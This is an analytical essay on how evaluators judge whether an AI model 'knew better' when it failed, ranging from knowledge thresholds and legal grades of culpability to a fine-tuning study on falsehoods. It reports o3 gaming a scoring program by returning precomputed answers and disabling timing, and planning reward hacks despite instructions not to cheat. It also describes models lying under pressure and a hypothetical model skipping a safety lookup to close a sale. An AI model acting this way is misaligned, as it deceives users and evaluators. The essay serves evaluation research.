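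One of METR's tasks asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software checked the program's output against a correct answer and timed it. o3's program found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it instead of doing the calculation, and disabled a step that the timing relied on. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

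The third condition, that the model was capable of something better, is easy to meet here. o3 may not have been able to write a program as fast as its score implied, but it could have submitted an honest attempt or said that it had failed.

METR had no fixed rule for how reliably a model must recognise its cheating. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were in line with what the user wanted. These replies show at least that it didn't say every exploit it was asked about went against the user's wishes. It may also have misunderstood those tasks, in which case its exploits there would be capability failures.

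METR handled other unclear cases individually. It left one task out of a count because the models had used forbidden operations but might have forgotten the instruction. On another task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

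An answer given afterwards shows that o3 could tell what the user wanted, which is all the fourth condition requires. It doesn't show that o3 was aware of this while writing the program. Suppose a driver parks without noticing a "residents only" sign. When someone asks whether she is allowed to park there, she looks up, sees the sign and says no. Her answer is correct and sincere, but she didn't know it when she parked. METR's question could likewise have drawn o3's attention to something it hadn't considered. The same applies to GPT-4o's admissions in MASK.

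METR has better evidence about what information o3 had when it acted. In one optimisation task, METR added instructions to the prompt, including not to cheat and to solve the task in the intended way. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to reward hack in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs. In these cases, the user's wishes were in the prompt before o3 acted. But o3 might not have recognised its plan as cheating, or it might have treated the task as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome, a possibility that METR raises.

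The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. OpenAI ran METR's automated classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and gave METR the 15 cases most likely to involve reward hacking, with ten random ones for comparison. The flagged reasoning described the exploits much as o3's visible output did. So o3 had planned the exploits, but this doesn't show that it realised the user would object.

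A model may be aware of the user's wishes even if its reasoning never mentions them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to detect that the model had used it. Working out a complicated exploit probably needs that kind of reasoning, but recognising that a user doesn't want a faked result may not. Instead of relying on the reasoning, an evaluator could describe the exploit to o3 before it starts work and ask whether the user would accept it. If o3 said no and then used the exploit anyway, the evaluator could rule out that it had overlooked the problem.

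### Training a model against its beliefs

All these evaluators assume that a falsehood the model knows to be false differs from one it doesn't know to be false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about whether this difference matters inside the model. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material about one subject, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues asked whether harmless falsehoods could do the same, and whether the effect depended on how strongly the model disbelieved them.

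The researchers' main model was Qwen3.6-27B. They had it write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. Another model sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In trivia, an answer at the lowest level put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers trained a separate copy of the main model on the answers at each level, and other copies on correct answers for comparison.

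Researchers measured the model's belief by the probability it gave to the true and false options in a multiple-choice question, and by a probe for truthfulness. Before training, both measures favoured the true answers more strongly as the alternatives became more wrong.

Models trained on mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time at the mildest level and over 60% of the time at the most extreme. The trend was the same for the other three subjects, and the models mostly kept their general ability. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote their own responses to new questions, but they still preferred the true option in multiple choice.

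This experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning answers the model disbelieves from the effect of learning answers that are merely wrong. A model that learns to say that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the sea may be learning to give absurd answers, and it might learn the same thing from absurd answers on subjects it knew nothing about. The researchers' other experiment handles this better because it keeps the falsehood the same and changes how the model learns it.

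For that experiment, the researchers chose 12 facts from recent news that the model already strongly believed, and wrote three sets of training data for each. One set stated the true outcome. In the "instructed-false" set, the answers came from a model that was instructed to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the "immersive-false" set, the answers came from a model that was given a description of a world in which the same false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions and descriptions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

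All the models trained on false outcomes learned to state them. To see whether the true fact survived underneath, the researchers used the probe to calculate

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

A positive value means the probe still rates the truth higher. Among the models trained on instructed-false data, those with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 figure appears to exclude one fact, about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. Models trained on the immersive-false data were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of them came to rate the falsehood as more true.

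Ordinary checks on training data would not detect the difference. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set, compared with at least 76% of data containing openly harmful medical or financial advice. A method that searches the model's activations for signs of traits such as dishonesty responded to the falsehoods, but about equally to both versions.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from internal inconsistency, in which a model asserts something it still represents as false. The comparison between the two false versions supports this, but the versions also differ enough in wording that a simple word-counting program can tell them apart. Training on answers written under orders to assert a falsehood may teach a model to follow such orders, which could affect both what it still believes and how it behaves elsewhere.

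The probe results from the two experiments also conflict. In the experiment with news items, misalignment was highest when the probe still clearly separated the truth from the trained falsehood. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, models trained on the more extreme answers were the most misaligned, but the probe separated the levels less well after that training. Only the multiple-choice results showed that these models still favoured the truth. Whether researchers conclude that a model was acting against its beliefs therefore depends partly on how they measure belief.

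There is fair evidence that the strength of a model's belief affects what it learns from a falsehood. There is less evidence for a sharp line between known and unknown falsehoods, because the effect increased gradually and the researchers didn't test facts about which the model had no belief. They could do that by training two similar models on identical false reports of a news event, one that had learned about the event in pre-training and one that had finished pre-training before it happened. If only the model that knew about the event became misaligned, its knowledge would have to be the cause, since both would have been trained on the same reports.

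## Where the threshold of knowing could be set

Deng and colleagues credited a model with being able to use the evidence after one correct answer, while Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six. A model that is right half the time on a question will meet the looser rule 50% of the time and the stricter one less than 2% of the time. Since evaluators can choose rules this far apart, a sceptic might argue as follows:

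1. The "knew better" test needs a yes-or-no answer to whether the model knew.
2. A model's knowledge varies by degree and from one prompt to another.
3. Any cut-off between knowing and not knowing is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, the test gives no determinate verdict.

The experiments leave little doubt that the variation exists, so the argument depends on whether the test needs a yes-or-no answer and whether every cut-off is arbitrary.

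### Verdicts without a sharp line

The Codex definition gives only sufficient conditions for misalignment. An evaluator can conclude that a model meets them or that this hasn't been shown, so she never has to declare that the model didn't know. This helps when there is little evidence, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold, because one of the conditions is that the model was "capable" of a better answer. It can be unclear whether a model that is right 30% of the time meets that condition.

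Barnes planned for unclear cases from the start. She wanted hired labellers to mark some outputs as clearly misaligned and others as clearly aligned, which would give lower and upper bounds on how often a model was obviously misaligned. Better methods would gradually reduce the number of ambiguous outputs.

Suppose labellers look at 1,000 outputs from each of two models. They mark 30 of the first model's outputs as clearly misaligned and 50 as ambiguous, so its misalignment rate is between 3% and 8%. For the second model, they mark 100 as clearly misaligned and 40 as ambiguous, so its rate is between 10% and 14%. The second model is worse wherever anyone draws the line. If 150 of the first model's outputs had been ambiguous, its range would have been 3–18%, and the labellers could not have ranked the two. Barnes thought the acceptable share of uncertain labels might depend on how far apart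 the models were. She also hoped for guarantees such as "less than 2% of outputs are obviously misaligned". If that guarantee has to hold wherever the line falls, the clear and ambiguous cases together must stay below 2%.

People can apply a vague word to clear cases without setting an exact boundary. For example, they call a man of 2.10 metres tall without deciding the minimum height that counts as tall. Likewise, a model clearly knows the capital of Australia if it answers "Canberra" in all 1,000 neutral samples and "Sydney" only to users who say they believe the capital is Sydney.

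But the clear cases may be a small share of the failures that matter. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and is right 98% of the time on 600 of them, 50% of the time on 200, and never on the other 200. In a single pass, it will make about 12, 100 and 200 errors on the three groups. The last 200 errors look like ignorance, which leaves about 112 that could count as misalignment. Nearly nine-tenths of those come from the middle group, a fifth of the questions, where it is unclear whether the model knew the answer. An evaluator who wants clear positive cases therefore has to look for prompts that make a model fail on questions it otherwise almost always gets right, as the pressure prompts in MASK do.

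Knowledge also differs from tallness in that it has no single scale. People who disagree about whether a man is tall still agree on who is taller, because they are comparing heights. But one model might be right 60% of the time however anyone asks, while another is always right when asked for Tom Cruise's mother and always wrong when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. An evaluator has to decide what kind of knowing she means before she can say which model knows the fact better.

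### How arbitrary the cut-offs are

Published cut-offs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of success is above a small value, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *FAITH* (2026), which sorts questions by what a model knows about them, requires one correct answer in six samples. Guan et al. and Calderon et al. require a majority, and MASK requires every neutral answer to agree.

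Much of this spread comes from differences in purpose. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* distinguishes accuracy, the chance of being right in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can produce the right answer at all. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A very low cut-off therefore makes sense for a developer whose software can check every attempt, but not for a user who asks once and has a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer.

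The rule in *FAITH* is harder to defend. Its rationale is that a model with a 50% chance of success would fail six times in a row only 1.6% of the time, so six failures suggest that it lacks the knowledge. But one success in six doesn't show that it has the knowledge, because a model with only a 10% chance of success would get at least one right about 47% of the time. *FAITH* partly addresses this by putting questions with mixed answers in a separate category, for "insufficient mastery of the knowledge to express it accurately".

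The number of samples also limits which cut-offs an evaluator can apply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that after zero successes in K samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. For 128 samples that is 2.3%, so 128 straight failures don't show that the success rate is below 1%. Showing that would take about 300 straight failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The paper counts a task as feasible only if the success rate is clearly above zero, to exclude lucky guesses, and mostly sets aside the tasks in between.

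The exact figure is arbitrary only within a range, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour could have been 48 but not 5 or 200. An evaluator can also check whether her choice matters. Calderon and colleagues plotted the share of questions on which a model's success rate was at least p, for a range of values of p. They interpreted the low end as availability (the model produces the right answer at least once) and the high end as robustness (it does so consistently). If a model counts as knowing an answer at both 0.5 and 0.9, choosing between those two thresholds doesn't change the result for that answer.

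The sceptic is therefore right that no argument will favour a threshold of 0.5 over 0.55. But once an evaluator has said what she wants to find out, she can rule out most of the possible thresholds.

### Five standards

An evaluator who says that a model knew the answer to a question it got wrong could mean at least five things:

1. Availability: some technique that adds no information about the fact can bring out the right answer more often than luck would.
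2. Usual answer: the model is right more than half the time when someone asks the question neutrally.
3. Every way of asking: the model is right more than half the time in every reasonable wording, direction and setting.
4. Could have answered: with the same facts in the prompt and the same time to think, the model would have given the right answer if that had been its aim.
5. Active knowledge: the right answer, or information that settles it, influenced what the model did during the run in which it failed.

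The availability standard is close to the Codex definition. It doesn't rely on the model's ordinary answers, so it can catch a model that has learned to hide what it knows. It is also cautious, since anything that training can bring out now might later surface without it. But it treats a name the model has forgotten the same as one it is withholding. Its verdicts also change when researchers invent a better elicitation technique, so a failure that counted as incompetence in 2024 could count as misalignment in 2026, although neither the model nor the conversation has changed.

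The usual-answer standard is easy to apply, and it matches what people ordinarily mean when they say that a colleague knows something. But the neutral question may be easier than the situation in which the model failed. A doctor who can name the right dose in a quiet office may get it wrong in an emergency because she can't work it out there, rather than because she is withholding it.

Requiring a model to answer correctly however the question is worded makes sense for someone who has to rely on it, since she can't predict how other people will phrase their questions. It also protects the model from being accused of knowing better because one lucky wording drew out the right answer. Under this standard, though, any consistent failure would count as proof that the model didn't know, even if the failure was a lie told under pressure. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only neutral questions,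 as MASK does, but then the standard is a stricter version of judging by the model's usual answer.

"Could have answered" fits the phrase "knew better" most naturally, because people blame someone for a wrong answer only if she was in a position to give the right one. It also excludes cues and retraining that the model did not have. But "could" is unclear. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that evaluating capabilities has become an important field without anyone examining what it means to say that a model can do something. In practice, an evaluator would keep the facts and the thinking time fixed and change only the parts of the prompt that affect the model's aim. She has to know which parts those are, which is sometimes the point in dispute. In the Codex experiment, the buggy examples might have changed the model's aim or confused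 it.

The standard of active knowledge comes closest to what people mean by lying. It would distinguish a driver who saw the "residents only" sign from one who didn't look up. But it requires evidence about a particular run, such as written reasoning, other actions that relied on the fact, or an experiment on the model's activations. An evaluator who finds no such evidence hasn't shown that the knowledge was inactive. This standard would also excuse a model whose training taught it never to recall inconvenient facts.

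### The standards applied to six cases

The table applies each standard to a model that has given a wrong answer. It assumes an open-ended question, on which lucky guesses are rare, and enough samples to rule out noise.

| What the evaluator finds | Availability | Usual answer | Every way of asking | Could have answered | Active knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time | Yes | No | No | Only if trying helps | Unknown |
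| Right forwards but not backwards (the user asked backwards) | For the fact, but not for the answer | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Right only with thinking | Yes | Only if the neutral question allows thinking | No | Only if the model was free to think | Probably not |
| Right only when given the first token | Probably | No | No | Rarely | Unknown |
| Right only according to a probe | Perhaps | No | No | No | Unknown |
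| Right when asked neutrally, wrong under pressure | Yes | Yes | No | Usually | Unknown |

A 30% success rate is far above luck but well below a majority, so the model knew the answer if the threshold is availability and didn't if the threshold is its usual answer. To test whether the model could have answered correctly, the evaluator can add an instruction to be accurate. If this raises the rate to 80%, the model was falling short of what it could do. If the rate stays at 30%, the model's aim was probably not the problem, and the user happened to get one of its wrong answers.

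The standards differ on what the model has to know in cases of the reversal curse. The model can name Pfeiffer when asked for Cruise's mother, but it can't answer the user's question, which asks for Pfeiffer's son. In Elga and Rayo's terms, it has access to the fact for the first task but not the second. The usual-answer standard gives "no" only if the evaluator asks the user's own question in neutral terms. If she asks for Cruise's mother instead, she will get a "yes" that doesn't show whether the model could have named Pfeiffer's son.

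When a model answers correctly only when it can think first, two of the verdicts depend on whether it was allowed to think. Either way, the answer was probably not active in the failing run, because the model hadn't yet retrieved it.

Giving a model the first token of an answer may reveal the answer as well as elicit it, so a correct response shows only that the answer was probably available to the model. "Rarely" allows for models that already had the right token among their leading candidates, which is a version of the 30% case.

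When only a probe finds the answer, the verdict under three of the standards is "no", because the model never gave the answer. Under availability it is "perhaps", depending on whether attaching a probe to a model counts as drawing on the model's own abilities. Under active knowledge it is "unknown" until an experiment shows that the model uses what the probe reads.

Ren and colleagues designed MASK for the last case. The answer is "yes" or "usually" under three standards, and "no" only under the standard that counts pressure as one more way of asking. "Usually" allows for pressure prompts that might distract the model, for example because they are long or add false claims that the model mistakes for evidence.

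The prompts in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) suggest how to check for this. The protocol pressures a model by contradicting its answer or confidently asserting a false one. It then asks for the fact again in several ways, including in a fresh context and in the same conversation with an instruction to set the user's claims aside. A correct answer in a fresh context shows only that the model normally knows the fact, while a correct answer in the same conversation shows that it could answer with all the distractions still present. The protocol also includes unrelated exchanges in which the model only has to reply with a given word, presumably to test whether the length of a conversation alone makes the model's answers worse.

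Even then, an evaluator would not know whether the answer was active when the model gave in. No success rate can show this, which is why many entries in the last column are "unknown".

### Reporting a degree

An evaluator could avoid choosing a threshold by reporting how much of a failure is due to the prompt. In an invented example, two models answer the same question. Model A is right in 92 of 100 neutral runs and 35 of 100 runs under pressure. Model B is right in 30 of 100 neutral runs and 10 of 100 runs under pressure.

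Under a majority threshold, Model A counts as knowing the answer and Model B doesn't. So all 65 of A's errors under pressure count as misalignment, while none of B's 90 do. Yet pressure reduced each model's right answers by a similar share, 62% for A and 67% for B.

The evaluator can instead estimate how many errors under pressure would have been right answers without it. Model B gave 20 fewer right answers under pressure, so at least 20 of its 90 errors would have been right. The most it could be is 30, since the model gives only 30 right answers when asked neutrally. In general, if n is the neutral success rate and u is the success rate under pressure,

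lowest share of errors due to pressure = (n − u) / (1 − u)

highest share = n / (1 − u), or 1 if that is smaller

The formulas, which assume that pressure lowers the success rate, give 22–33% for model B and 88–100% for model A. The evaluator can say that most of model B's errors would have happened without pressure, but that pressure caused at least 20 of them, which the majority threshold would have missed. These figures compare two prompts, whereas the split into bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues use describes the answers to one prompt. They don't show whether pressure changed the model's goal or merely confused it.

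Other researchers have replaced yes or no with several categories. *KScope* (2025) looks at which of the possible answers a model favours. Suppose the options for the capital of Australia are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. A model that favours Canberra alone has consistent correct knowledge, and one that favours both Canberra and Sydney has conflicting correct knowledge. A model that favours Sydney alone has consistent wrong knowledge, and one that favours both Sydney and Melbourne has conflicting wrong knowledge. A model that favours all three equally has no knowledge. This separates models with conflicting correct knowledge from those with none, although both may be right less than half the time.

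An average over many questions can hide the same kind of difference. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore reports a floor, the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share it solves at least once. A model that succeeds in 60% of all attempts might always solve six tasks out of ten and never solve the other four, so its floor and ceiling are both 60%. Another model with the same average might solve nine of the ten tasks on some attempts but none on every attempt, so its floor is zero and its ceiling is 90%. The first model's failures all look like incompetence. Most of the second model's failures are on tasks it sometimes solves, so whether it knew better is open to dispute in those cases.

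The "every way of asking" standard also has a graded version. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from a strict idea in philosophy, that a belief is stable only if it stays above some threshold of probability whatever else one supposes, as long as one doesn't disbelieve it. One exception is enough to break this rule, so they measure the proportion of suppositions that a belief survives:

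stability of P = (suppositions x for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold) / (all suppositions x)

In one illustration, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is therefore more fragile, although it looks just as strong when considered alone.

Probes estimated these probabilities in 12 models and three subjects. A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones changed more when a user repeatedly challenged the model, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Measuring stability as well as confidence therefore helps predict which answers a model will abandon. But a false belief can also be stable, so stability doesn't measure knowledge. The probe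 also sets a separate threshold for each model and subject, which can be as low as about one-third, a weak sense of "belief".

Even when a result is expressed as a degree, a developer needs some kind of cut-off to act on it. If she learns that pressure caused 22–33% of a model's errors, she still has to decide whether to retrain the model.

### Letting the cost of mistakes set the threshold

The threshold could be set according to how serious a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more serious it would be to wrongly accept a hypothesis, the surer a scientist must be before accepting it.

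For the "knew better" test, there are two mistakes to avoid. An evaluator may call an ignorant model misaligned, which costs F (a false alarm), or call a misaligned model ignorant, which costs M (a miss). If r is the probability that the model knew better, a verdict of misalignment has an expected cost of (1 − r)F and a verdict of incompetence has an expected cost of rM. Misalignment is the cheaper verdict when

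r > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs £3,000 in needless retraining. For a trivia game, missing a real problem might cost £1,000, so the evaluator should conclude that the model is misaligned only if r is above 0.75. For a customer-service model that may be hiding a fire risk, a miss might cost £57,000, which would lower the threshold to 0.05.

This rule sets how sure the evaluator has to be, not what "knew" means. Some philosophers make the stronger claim, known as pragmatic encroachment, that the stakes affect whether someone knows something. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, introduces the idea with two nearly identical-looking sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one with a nut-free spread. The host noted which was which when she put them in the fridge, so most people would say she knows the one on the right is nut-free. After she learns that a guest has a severe peanut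 allergy, it is less obvious that she still knows this.

In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath argue for the stronger claim with a case from the philosopher Keith DeRose. Keith wants to deposit a cheque on Friday, but the queue is long. He was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it was open. If little depends on the deposit, he seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. Now suppose that missing the deposit would be a disaster, but his evidence is the same. If he still knows that the bank will be open, he also knows that waiting will turn out best, and someone who knows which option will turn out best should take it. But he plainly shouldn't wait without checking, so Fantl and McGrath conclude that he doesn't know the bank will be open.

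Fantl and McGrath admit that their conclusion is hard to accept. It implies that a person who has checked more carefully than her neighbour could fail to know what the neighbour knows, merely because more depends on it for her. DeRose avoids this by saying that the stakes change what a speaker means by "know", not whether anyone knows. Fantl and McGrath reply that his view has a similar oddity, since the better-informed person still can't truthfully say "I know" when her neighbour can.

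Surveys of ordinary people haven't settled whether stakes affect judgments about who knows something, and *The stakes effect* calls the experimental data "inconclusive at best". Rose, Machery, Stich and their colleagues (2019) gave versions of the bank case to 4,504 people in 15 countries and found no effect of stakes at any site. But *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, found that the result depends on the form of the question. Stakes made no difference when the evidence was fixed and people judged whether someone knew, but they did when people judged how much evidence someone would have to collect before she knew.

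An evaluator decides before a test how many samples to draw, and afterwards she judges whether they show that the model knew. Even those who reject pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake, can accept that she should draw more samples when more depends on the result.

Applying pragmatic encroachment to the model itself would push the "knew better" test in the wrong direction. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about whether a heater can catch fire. Higher stakes make knowledge harder to have, so 95% might be enough to know a trivia answer but too little to know about the fire risk. A false statement about the heater would then count as incompetence because the danger was so great. The cost rule instead makes the evaluator readier to suspect misalignment when missing it would do more harm.

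It is also unclear whose stakes would count. A customer may lose her house, while the model loses nothing in any obvious sense. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, points out that philosophers have hardly examined the notion of stakes, and distinguishes the stakes of an event, of knowing and of acting. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* gives practical concerns a more modest role. On this view, a person believes something outright only if she is confident enough to be willing to act on it. The threshold for belief can then change with the situation without any change in what the evidence supports.

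The simplest course for an evaluator is to measure knowledge the same way whatever the stakes, and to let the stakes determine how much evidence she needs and what she does about the result. In the bank case, though, Keith would still be at fault if he waited, because he would be taking a serious risk without checking. A model that is only 95% sure that a heater is safe, and says "yes, it's safe", is at fault in the same way, and neither "misaligned" nor "incompetent" describes this fault very well.

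### How the law grades knowledge

Criminal law has categories for such cases. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for many US states' criminal codes, distinguishes people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The first category depends on what the person is aiming at, while the other three depend mainly on what she was aware of or should have been. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart for a model that tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dessert is safe.

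| Grade | What the Code requires about a circumstance | Rough counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly | Awareness that it exists, or of a high probability that it does | Gives a 95% probability that the dessert contains nuts |
| Recklessly | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Gives a 30% probability and doesn't mention it |
| Negligently | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Can state both facts about frangipane but never combines them |

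Under the Code's "high probability" rule for partial knowledge, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The Code doesn't say how high the probability must be. Marcus explains in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness* that the drafters had in mind people who are aware that something is probably true and choose not to find out. An example would be someone who carries a suitcase for a stranger, suspects it contains drugs and avoids looking inside.

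States set this threshold differently. Delaware has adopted the rule almost word for word, according to FindLaw's *Knowledge of high probability*. Montana's version, as the North Dakota Legislature quotes it in a comparison of state laws, leaves out the exception for people who actually believe otherwise. Wisconsin requires only that the person believe the fact exists. In *State v. Nations*, reproduced in Open Casebook, a Missouri court read its state's law as requiring actual knowledge, which excludes people who deliberately avoid learning the truth.

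Suppose a probe gives an 80% probability that a dessert contains nuts, while the model always answers "no nuts" to neutral questions. If the neutral answers show what the model believes, the exception for actual disbelief would excuse it. Under Montana's rule, the model would count as knowing if the probe's reading amounted to awareness. So an evaluator who adopted a legal rule would still have to decide which measurement shows what the model believes.

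The doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who keep themselves ignorant. According to FindLaw's summary of Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court named two basic requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court meant this test to be stricter than recklessness or negligence. In a passage from United States v. Jewell (1976), reproduced by the legal research site Alexi, the court justified the doctrine by saying that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable".

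Models that can use tools could meet a version of both requirements. Suppose a model's written reasoning says that the dessert probably contains nuts and that looking up the ingredients would spoil the sale, and the model then skips the lookup and tells the guest that the dessert is safe. The model never confirmed the fact, so it might not count as knowing under a strict version of the active-knowledge standard, but it would under the doctrine of wilful blindness. A model that skipped the lookup to save time, without suspecting anything, would be negligent at most.

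The comparison with models fails partly because the legal grades depend on awareness. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, and a number in a model's output is not evidence that the model is conscious of anything. An evaluator can replace awareness with a probability that affects the model's behaviour, but this is a new rule that only resembles the legal one.

Courts also assume that a person who can state a fact one way can state it another way. If a witness testifies that the defendant named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother on Monday, a jury can safely infer that he could have named Pfeiffer's son on Tuesday. The same inference may be false for a model. However, an evaluator can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, which no court can do with a defendant.

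Courts and evaluators also have different purposes. A criminal court decides whether to punish someone, so it demands strong proof and accepts that some guilty people will go free. An evaluator mostly wants to predict what a model will do next and fix the model. A false alarm may lead to nothing worse than some needless retraining, so she may reasonably act on evidence too weak to convict a person.

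Negligence is the hardest grade to apply to models. The Code compares the accused with what "a reasonable person would observe" in the same situation. Juries know roughly what to expect of people, but nobody has a comparable sense of what a reasonable model would notice. Most people who could state both facts about a Bakewell tart would see the danger at once, while a capable model may miss it whenever it answers without thinking. Its developers could have found this out by testing. If they released it to advise people with allergies without testing for this, negligence would describe their conduct better than the model's.
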